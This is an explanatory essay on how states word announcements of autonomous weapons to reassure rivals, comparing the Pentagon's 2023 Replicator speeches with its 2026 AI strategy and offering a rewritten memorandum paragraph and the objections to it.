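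CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that a signal can be powerful when government and industry send it together. Conflicting messages from the two can weaken it. If the company that builds Arland's boats advertises them abroad as long-range hunters, Borland will wonder whether to believe the advertisement or the minister. CSET also recommends testing signals in war games and in talks with rivals, which would show the ministry how officers, rather than voters, understand a draft.

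The announcement of the boats could include a paragraph like this:

> "Arland will give Borland's navy 14 days' notice of every live-fire trial. We will publish our rules for reviewing the boats and report each year how many designs have failed. A duty officer at Karsund will answer a direct line to Borland's naval headquarters at any hour, and we invite Borland to agree rules for encounters at sea."

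Borland can check the notice, the report and the telephone line within a year. If Arland neglects them, Borland will have reason to doubt the five-mile limit too.

### Checking what the software does

The firing limit itself is much harder to check. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with nuclear weapons, where inspectors can rely on physical measurements. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts developed a detector that distinguished the two by their neutron emissions. No comparable instrument can show what an AI system will do. Researchers are developing methods to explain how neural networks reach decisions, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet produce evidence all experts would accept.

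As Patell and Guest explain for AI in general, Borland would have to confirm both that the systems it knows about have the promised limits and that no secret systems exist without them. An inspection at Karsund could help Borland check the boats there, but it would reveal nothing about a second fleet in a closed shipyard. Arland could also change the software after the inspectors left.

A cryptographic fingerprint could help Borland detect later changes to the software. It is a short code that anyone can calculate from a piece of software, and it changes if even one line of the software does. Arland could give Borland the fingerprint without the software, and inspectors could compare it with the fingerprint of the software on a boat they picked at random. A match would indicate that Arland hadn't altered the software, but it wouldn't show what the software does. Borland would also still have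 to trust the device that read the software.

Until better verification methods exist, Arland should treat the limits it sets in software as promises about its conduct, which Borland can check mainly by watching where the boats go and when they fire.

### Whether reassurance gives too much away

Patell and Guest argue that restraint is meant to benefit the state that practises it, since even a war it would probably win could be extremely damaging. This is their reply to a legislator in Arland who might object that the country should not restrict itself to please a rival. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning a nuclear war.

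This reply is convincing when the state gives up something it doesn't need. The five-mile limit prevents Arland from using the boats for raids, which it says it doesn't want to do, but leaves Karsund just as well defended if Borland turns out to be planning a war. A promise to keep Arland's warships in harbour would be different, because Arland might need them to help an ally.

The objection is stronger when it concerns later demands. Patell and Guest acknowledge that once a state can make binding promises, rivals may press it for unreasonable ones. Arland can reduce that risk by deciding in advance what it will not offer. It can also make a promise conditional, but the condition should be something both sides can observe, such as Borland's armed boats staying out of Arland's waters. If Arland could withdraw "whenever security requires", Borland would have little reason to value the promise.

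### Where international commitments stood in late 2026

Arland's minister may gain little credibility from citing an international agreement, because governments could break most of the existing ones on military AI with few consequences. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 governments have endorsed it. It calls for rigorous testing, senior review of the most consequential uses, and the ability to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. But it is not legally binding and provides for no inspections, and China and Russia have not joined. Arland could still make good use of it by publishing how the boats meet each point.

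The United States and China have also stopped endorsing the documents produced by a series of summits on responsible military AI. Both supported the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the next year, the United States endorsed the final document but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither country signed, and only 35 of the 85 countries present did.

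The American and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Their presidents' statement that November on human control of nuclear weapons is still the clearest commitment the two countries have made together on military AI, though it does not cover armed drones. It was probably easy to make, since neither president had a reason to give up that control and outsiders would struggle to detect a breach.

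Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, said in Beijing in mid-2026 that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. He thought countries broadly agreed that humans must control the use of force and that AI should stay out of nuclear command (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). He hoped the United States and China would discuss a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. Unofficial exchanges continue. In September, for example, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented an American and a Chinese view of steps the two countries could take.

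Conditions for treaties are generally poor. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, and see confidence-building measures as more practical for now.

The UN talks in Geneva, held under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have also moved slowly. In 2019 the convention's members agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). Government experts then worked on a longer text on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus" (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025), which let governments agree to a sentence without committing themselves to it. Meanwhile, the UN secretary-general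 and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had called for a binding agreement by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*.

The members met in November to decide what to do next. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Because every member has a veto, the majority repeatedly weakened the text to win over Russia and the United States. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the draft still directed governments to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and they were removed by 3:30 a.m.

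The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and it left open whether the result would be legally binding. Løvold, who supports a treaty, considers this a failure. The decision goes slightly further than the previous mandate, which was to "consider and formulate" only "a set of elements of an instrument" (UNODA, 2025). But any member can still block the outcome.

Supporters of a treaty may now negotiate outside the convention, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and the countries that build the most autonomous weapons might likewise stay out of a treaty on them. Arland's minister cannot reassure Borland by saying that the boats comply with the Geneva decision, because the decision contains no rules to comply with. The two countries could agree on firing limits and a direct line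 between their navies without waiting for the Geneva talks to produce rules.

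## Two Pentagon announcements compared, and one rewritten

Arland's minister has to get one short statement right. But a real defence ministry explains a programme to different audiences over several months, and journalists choose which phrases the rest of the world hears. This happened with both the drone programme the Pentagon launched in 2023 and the AI strategy it launched in 2026, though officials described the two in very different words.

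On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, told a defence industry conference in Washington about Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She gave more detail on 6 September, at a conference run by the trade publication Defense News. Hicks and her speechwriter, Sherman, write in *Move Fast and Scale* (June 2026) that the first speech had grown too long, so they moved part of it into the second. Hicks called the systems "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing some. She intended some for surveillance alone and others for combat, according to Klare's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (2023).

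The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, issued its AI strategy on 9 January as a memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth. He launched it three days later at SpaceX's Starbase site in Texas, as Machi reported in *Pentagon Reveals New AI ‘Acceleration’ Strategy* (2026). The strategy covers the whole department, so much of it has little to do with weapons. One of its seven projects, for example, gives AI models to three million military and civilian staff. The project closest to autonomous weapons is Swarm Forge, in which combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI.

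| | Replicator speeches, 2023 | AI strategy and launch speech, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Date** | 28 August and 6 September | Memorandum on 9 January, speech on 12 January |
| **Immediate audience** | Two defence conferences | Senior Pentagon leaders and commanders; then SpaceX staff, technology companies and members of Congress |
| **Programme** | Thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months | Seven AI projects, from combat experiments to office software |
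| **Stated purpose** | Offset China's larger numbers and deter an attack | Become an "AI-first" force that can "deter and, if necessary, win" |
| **Claim of advantage** | Help a "determined defender"; also "gain military advantage faster" | "Military AI Dominance" |
| **Human control** | A "responsible and ethical approach" | Lawful use; no account of who approves an attack |
| **Race language** | A "generational competition for advantage" | "A race"; "AI arms race"; "win this race" |
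| **Commitments** | A delivery deadline, and no request for new money in fiscal 2024 | Monthly progress reports, and new AI models within 30 days of their release |

The Pentagon's commitments in the bottom row are to Congress, the troops and itself, and a rival gains nothing if the Pentagon keeps them.

### Mixed messages in both

In September Hicks said that the new systems could help a "determined defender" stop a larger aggressor from achieving its objectives, according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023). That is close to a definition of deterrence by denial and is one of the more modest claims a state can make for a weapon. But in the same speech she said that Replicator would help the United States "gain military advantage faster", which is closer to saying "We lead".

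The department's own news story added a stronger claim in its second paragraph, that new capabilities will continue American "dominance in military affairs". The phrase is the reporter's, not a quotation from Hicks, but a Chinese analyst reading the official page would have seen "dominance" long before "determined defender".

The August speech was mixed too. Hicks said that "competition does not mean conflict" and that the goal was always to deter, according to VOA's *Innovation Key to U.S. Defense in Competition with the PRC*. But she also described a competition for advantage that would last a generation.

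Hegseth was more consistent. In six pages he used "Military AI Dominance" five times and "race" five times. He mentioned deterrence once, when describing a project to move it from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure". He didn't explain the phrase, and a rival could easily take "pressure" to mean coercion.

Even so, Hegseth's memorandum and speech contain milder material. He wrote that innovation by American companies was fuelling the race, so on his account the Pentagon is partly racing to keep up with its own suppliers. The phrase "AI arms race" appears in a paragraph about designing systems with easily replaced parts. Neither the memorandum nor the speech names China, which Hicks named repeatedly. In the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he declared that the United States was "done running a peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries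 ran a "wartime arms race". Shortly afterwards, he also gave a defensive reason for dominance, to stop adversaries from using AI to put Americans at risk.

On human control, Hicks was reassuring but vague. She promised to develop the systems under the department's "responsible and ethical approach" and said they would "empower our warfighters" (TWZ, 2023). The promise had some content, because the department had published its revised Directive 3000.09 that January. But China still couldn't tell from it which of the thousands of systems could choose their own targets.

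Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" to mean AI that is truthful, secure and lawful. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, and listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to fast deployment. He also set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, so a rival's analyst could reasonably ask whether the board can waive the directive's reviews of autonomous weapons, a question the memorandum leaves open.

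Hegseth also wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", an ambiguous phrase. Alignment can mean agreement between departments or, in AI research, making a system do what people intend. The phrase could therefore be read as an ordinary management instruction to stop waiting for every office to agree, or as an order to field weapons that may not do what their operators intend, which would alarm almost anyone.

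### How a phrase written for one audience reaches the others

Hicks had to satisfy several groups at once. Senate appropriators had just objected to giving the Pentagon blanket authority to start new projects between budgets, so she stressed that Replicator would use existing money. In October 2023 the House Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation (2023) held a hearing on what Replicator was and whether it could work. By the following August the department had given Congress nearly 40 briefings, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon No. 2 Hicks defends her Replicator drone initiative after Hill scrutiny*.

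Suppliers wanted to know that orders were coming. On the day of the August speech, David Norquist, who runs the industry association that hosted it, praised Replicator as a plan to "deter and outpace China" (NDIA, 2023). "Outpace" brings back the comparison with China that "determined defender" avoids. Hicks later used the word herself in a January 2025 speech titled "Outpacing the PRC", although one of the speech's four lessons was to attend to one's own actions and words (Olay, *Deputy Defense Secretary outlines plan tied to strategic competition with China*).

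Troops heard that the drones would put fewer people in the line of fire. In Japan, a US ally, The Japan Times (2023) said the drones were meant to deter a possible invasion of Taiwan. In Hong Kong, the South China Morning Post quoted the same speech and said such drones could put pressure on Beijing.

Reporters can also accidentally reverse the meaning of a phrase. Hicks said that China's biggest advantage was mass: "More ships. More missiles. More people." The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon to produce thousands of autonomous weapon systems to counter China* (2023) turned this description of China's forces into an American plan, reporting that the United States intended to respond with "more ships. More missiles. More people." Short, rhythmic fragments are easy to separate from the sentence that explains them. Although duller, a full sentence such as "China has more ships and missiles than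 we can match" would have been harder to misreport.

Hicks and Sherman took more care over the wording than most officials do. They drafted a press release and answers to likely questions before they had settled the programme, and worked with intelligence experts on language for the Chinese military and for allies. They published the aim and the timetable but kept most of the systems secret, giving the details to Congress and cleared companies in classified briefings. The secrecy protected the weapons but annoyed journalists and investors, and Hicks and Sherman concede that it attracted more attention than Replicator deserved. China knew that thousands of systems were coming, but not how far most of them could travel or what they could attack.

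An official speaking at a trade conference can't assume that only the attendees will hear the speech. A year after the launch, Chinese state television showed a passage of Hicks's August speech that it had taken from the Pentagon's website.

Foreign governments can read internal orders too. Hegseth addressed his memorandum to subordinates, and "speed wins" is a clear instruction to a manager who has waited months for permission to use some software. He also told them to take a "wartime approach" to obstacles, which presumably meant that they should stop tolerating delay. Officials in Beijing could take the same words to mean that the Pentagon expects a war and will treat weapons testing as a delay.

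### What followed

A few days after Hicks's first speech, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, aired a segment called "Pentagon Launches 'Replicator' Plan Against China". The segment showed a hologram of Hicks beside the newsreader in a virtual room. In August 2024, CCTV's military channel aired a half-hour special on Replicator that called the programme a "conspiracy". Hicks and Sherman also quote Chinese reactions in open sources that dismissed Replicator as "wishful thinking" and "a fantasy".

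In the earlier model of a rival's decision, a commentator who calls Replicator a fantasy thinks there is little chance that the advantage is real (a low *p*), while one who calls it a conspiracy thinks the United States would probably misuse it (a high *q*). Hicks and Sherman conclude that their words "had touched a nerve". They may be right, but they were judging the effect of their own programme, and state television also tries to entertain and persuade viewers at home. The broadcasts are weak evidence of what the Chinese military decided to buy.

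Going by the public record, Replicator delivered less by its deadline than Hicks had announced. In October 2023 Bryan Clark, a defence analyst, told Congress there was little evidence the Pentagon could field thousands of useful systems in two years. Hicks approved the first group of systems that December, and troops received the first of them in May 2024. A former official said the military had received "hundreds" by June 2025, with thousands more on contract. Hicks and Sherman don't know whether the total reached "multiple thousands" by the end of August 2025. They left office in January 2025 believing the programme was on schedule.

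That gap is a drawback of announcing a large number early. A Chinese planner who believed Hicks would have prepared for thousands of drones in 2025, when American forces may have had only hundreds.

Replicator continued after the change of administration. Hegseth told Congress in 2025 that the programme had made "enormous strides" and would strengthen deterrence. It then moved to the autonomous warfare group, for which the Pentagon later requested $54.6 billion, compared with about $1 billion over two years for Replicator's first phase.

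On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to bring the military's scattered drone efforts together. It would be the country's 12th combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026), and each of the armed services would set up a matching command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Hegseth promised the "fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (Weeks, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). The phrase may inspire an American audience, but a rival also learns from it how little time it has to respond.

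An internal memorandum of 30 November sets target dates of 7 January for sending President Trump the name of the command's first commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memorandum, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes the command's approved mission, which is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and deliver "persistent combat power, while winning the cost exchange" (making the enemy spend more than you do). The mission is milder than the January strategy because it doesn't use the words "dominance" or "race". But it also doesn't mention defence or deterrence, so a rival has to guess what the combat power is for.

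Hegseth named the project to create the command after the 1415 battle of Agincourt, where an outnumbered English army with longbows beat French knights in expensive armour. He was making much the same point as Hicks, that cheap weapons in large numbers can defeat costly ones. However, Hicks's outnumbered force was defending itself, whereas the English army at Agincourt had invaded France.

### Why the comparison can't isolate the effect of the words

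We would learn little about the effect of wording by asking which announcement alarmed China more, because so much else changed between 2023 and 2026. Replicator was a small programme that used existing money, while Hegseth promoted his strategy alongside a proposed defence budget of $1.5 trillion. He also boasted that American forces could reach "downtown Tehran or downtown Caracas" unseen, and a rival would probably give such operations more weight than the wording of an announcement. Between the two announcements, China had also displayed its own autonomous weapons at its 2025 parade, and AI had become far more capable.

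The wording may also reflect what each administration wanted, since officials who seek dominance are more likely to use that word. If China armed in response, it might have been reacting to an aim it could already see in American budgets and deployments, and gentler wording would then have changed little.

A better comparison would keep the programme the same and change only the description. Hegseth's praise for Replicator in 2025 comes fairly close, since he and Hicks were describing the same drones. But both told Americans that the drones would deter an attack, so there is little difference in wording to test. Hicks's speeches, nine days apart, don't offer a good test either. She introduced the "determined defender" while the programme stayed the same, but CCTV's first segment probably aired before she used the phrase, and comparing one broadcast with another would prove very little.

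The two announcements are more useful as drafting examples. They show which phrases officials use when rushed, and where a different sentence could have served the same purpose.

### One paragraph of the 2026 memorandum, rewritten

The paragraph headed "Speed Wins" is a good candidate. In it Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, called the speed of development and adoption "decisive", and accepted the risk of imperfect alignment. He then ordered the department's AI office to measure how quickly each project deploys and to report the results every month. The order itself is reasonable, since Hicks had also struggled with slow approvals. The version below keeps it. The wording is this reference's own draft, not a Pentagon text:

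> "The Department will use AI to help American and allied forces defeat an attack, and to speed up everyday work. Commercial AI changes within months, while our approvals can take years. The Chief Digital and AI Office will therefore report every month how long each of the seven projects is taking to reach its users, and which tests each system has passed and failed. We will not skip testing, or any review that Directive 3000.09 requires, to field an autonomous weapon by a deadline. Before anyone uses such a weapon, a named commander will set its permitted targets, area and time limit, and will be responsible for the result. We will publish how many of these weapons we review each year and how many we reject. We will give China's military advance notice of large live-fire drone exercises in the western Pacific, and we invite it to do the same."

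| Sentence | The choice behind it |
|---|---|
| "The Department will use AI to help…" | It replaces "dominance" with a claim of denial. It also separates weapons from office software, so that nobody takes the whole strategy for a weapons programme. |
| "Commercial AI changes within months…" | It creates urgency with a fact about the department's own delays. Staff can fix those, and the sentence doesn't require them to believe in an arms race. |
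| "The Chief Digital and AI Office will therefore measure…" | It keeps Hegseth's order, so managers still have to move faster. |
| "It will report those times every month…" | It puts test results beside delivery times. A manager who skips tests to look fast will have fewer results to show. |
| "No deadline will excuse…" | It removes the doubt about whether the new board can waive weapons reviews. The update that President Trump ordered may change which reviews the directive requires. |
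| "Before anyone uses such a weapon…" | It states what a person decides and when, in place of "responsible" or "appropriate". |
| "We will publish how many…" | It gives outsiders a figure to look for each year without naming any weapon. Failure to publish would be noticeable. |
| "We will give China's military advance notice…" | It offers a commitment that China can check at the next exercise. Naming China is deliberate, because a promise to no one in particular is easy to forget. |

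The redraft's promises to report failed tests, name a responsible commander, publish the number of rejected weapons and notify China are policies, so somebody with authority would have to approve them. If that person refuses one, the drafter should delete the sentence that promises it. Softening it to "we will seek to be transparent" would bring back the kind of noncommittal statement that the redraft is meant to replace.

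### Objections to the redraft

A hawkish critic would say that the redraft gives cautious officials new excuses for delay. Hegseth wanted to shock a slow bureaucracy, and "measure how long each project takes" is unlikely to do that. A commander who must personally "answer for the result" may hesitate when delay would lose a battle. Advance notice would also give Chinese spy ships time to get into position. The critic could add that careful wording seems to have achieved nothing, since Chinese state television called Hicks's programme a conspiracy even though she spoke of a "determined defender".

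That last point is fair, because nobody has shown that modest wording calms Beijing. But there is no good evidence that "dominance" deters Beijing better, and the redraft doesn't give up any weapon. The objection about spy ships is weaker, since large exercises are hard to hide and China would probably watch them anyway. The department could also exclude the most sensitive trials from the promise, as long as it said so.

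An analyst in Beijing would start with the words "defeat an attack". China claims Taiwan as its territory and regards American help in defending it as interference in its internal affairs. The analyst would therefore see what Washington calls defence as preparation to fight China close to its own coast. Drones that could sink an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait might also be able to strike Chinese ports, and the redraft gives no limit on their range. The analyst could also point out that a commander can set "any ship" as a permitted target, that outsiders can't check this, and that the next secretary could withdraw the whole text.

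Better wording can't remove the disagreement over Taiwan. A range limit would help more, but the Pentagon might refuse to give one for a good military reason, which is that distances in the Pacific are so large. The analyst would still learn something from whether the United States gave notice of exercises.

An arms-control advocate would object that the redraft regulates machines that kill but doesn't address whether anyone should build them. Klare reports that when Hicks announced Replicator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch said that letting machines take human life crossed "a moral line". On that view, a commander who sets a weapon's limits in advance doesn't control what it does later. The advocate might also worry that reassuring language makes a large build-up easier to accept, and that monthly delivery figures will still push managers to hurry.

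The redraft addresses only part of this. The test results should reduce some of the hurry, but the text lets a weapon choose its own targets, which could include people. An official who could get one more sentence approved might add that the weapons will attack only ships, aircraft and other military equipment. That would bring the text closer to the Red Cross's recommendation, though commanders would probably resist a rule that stopped them from using the drones against infantry.
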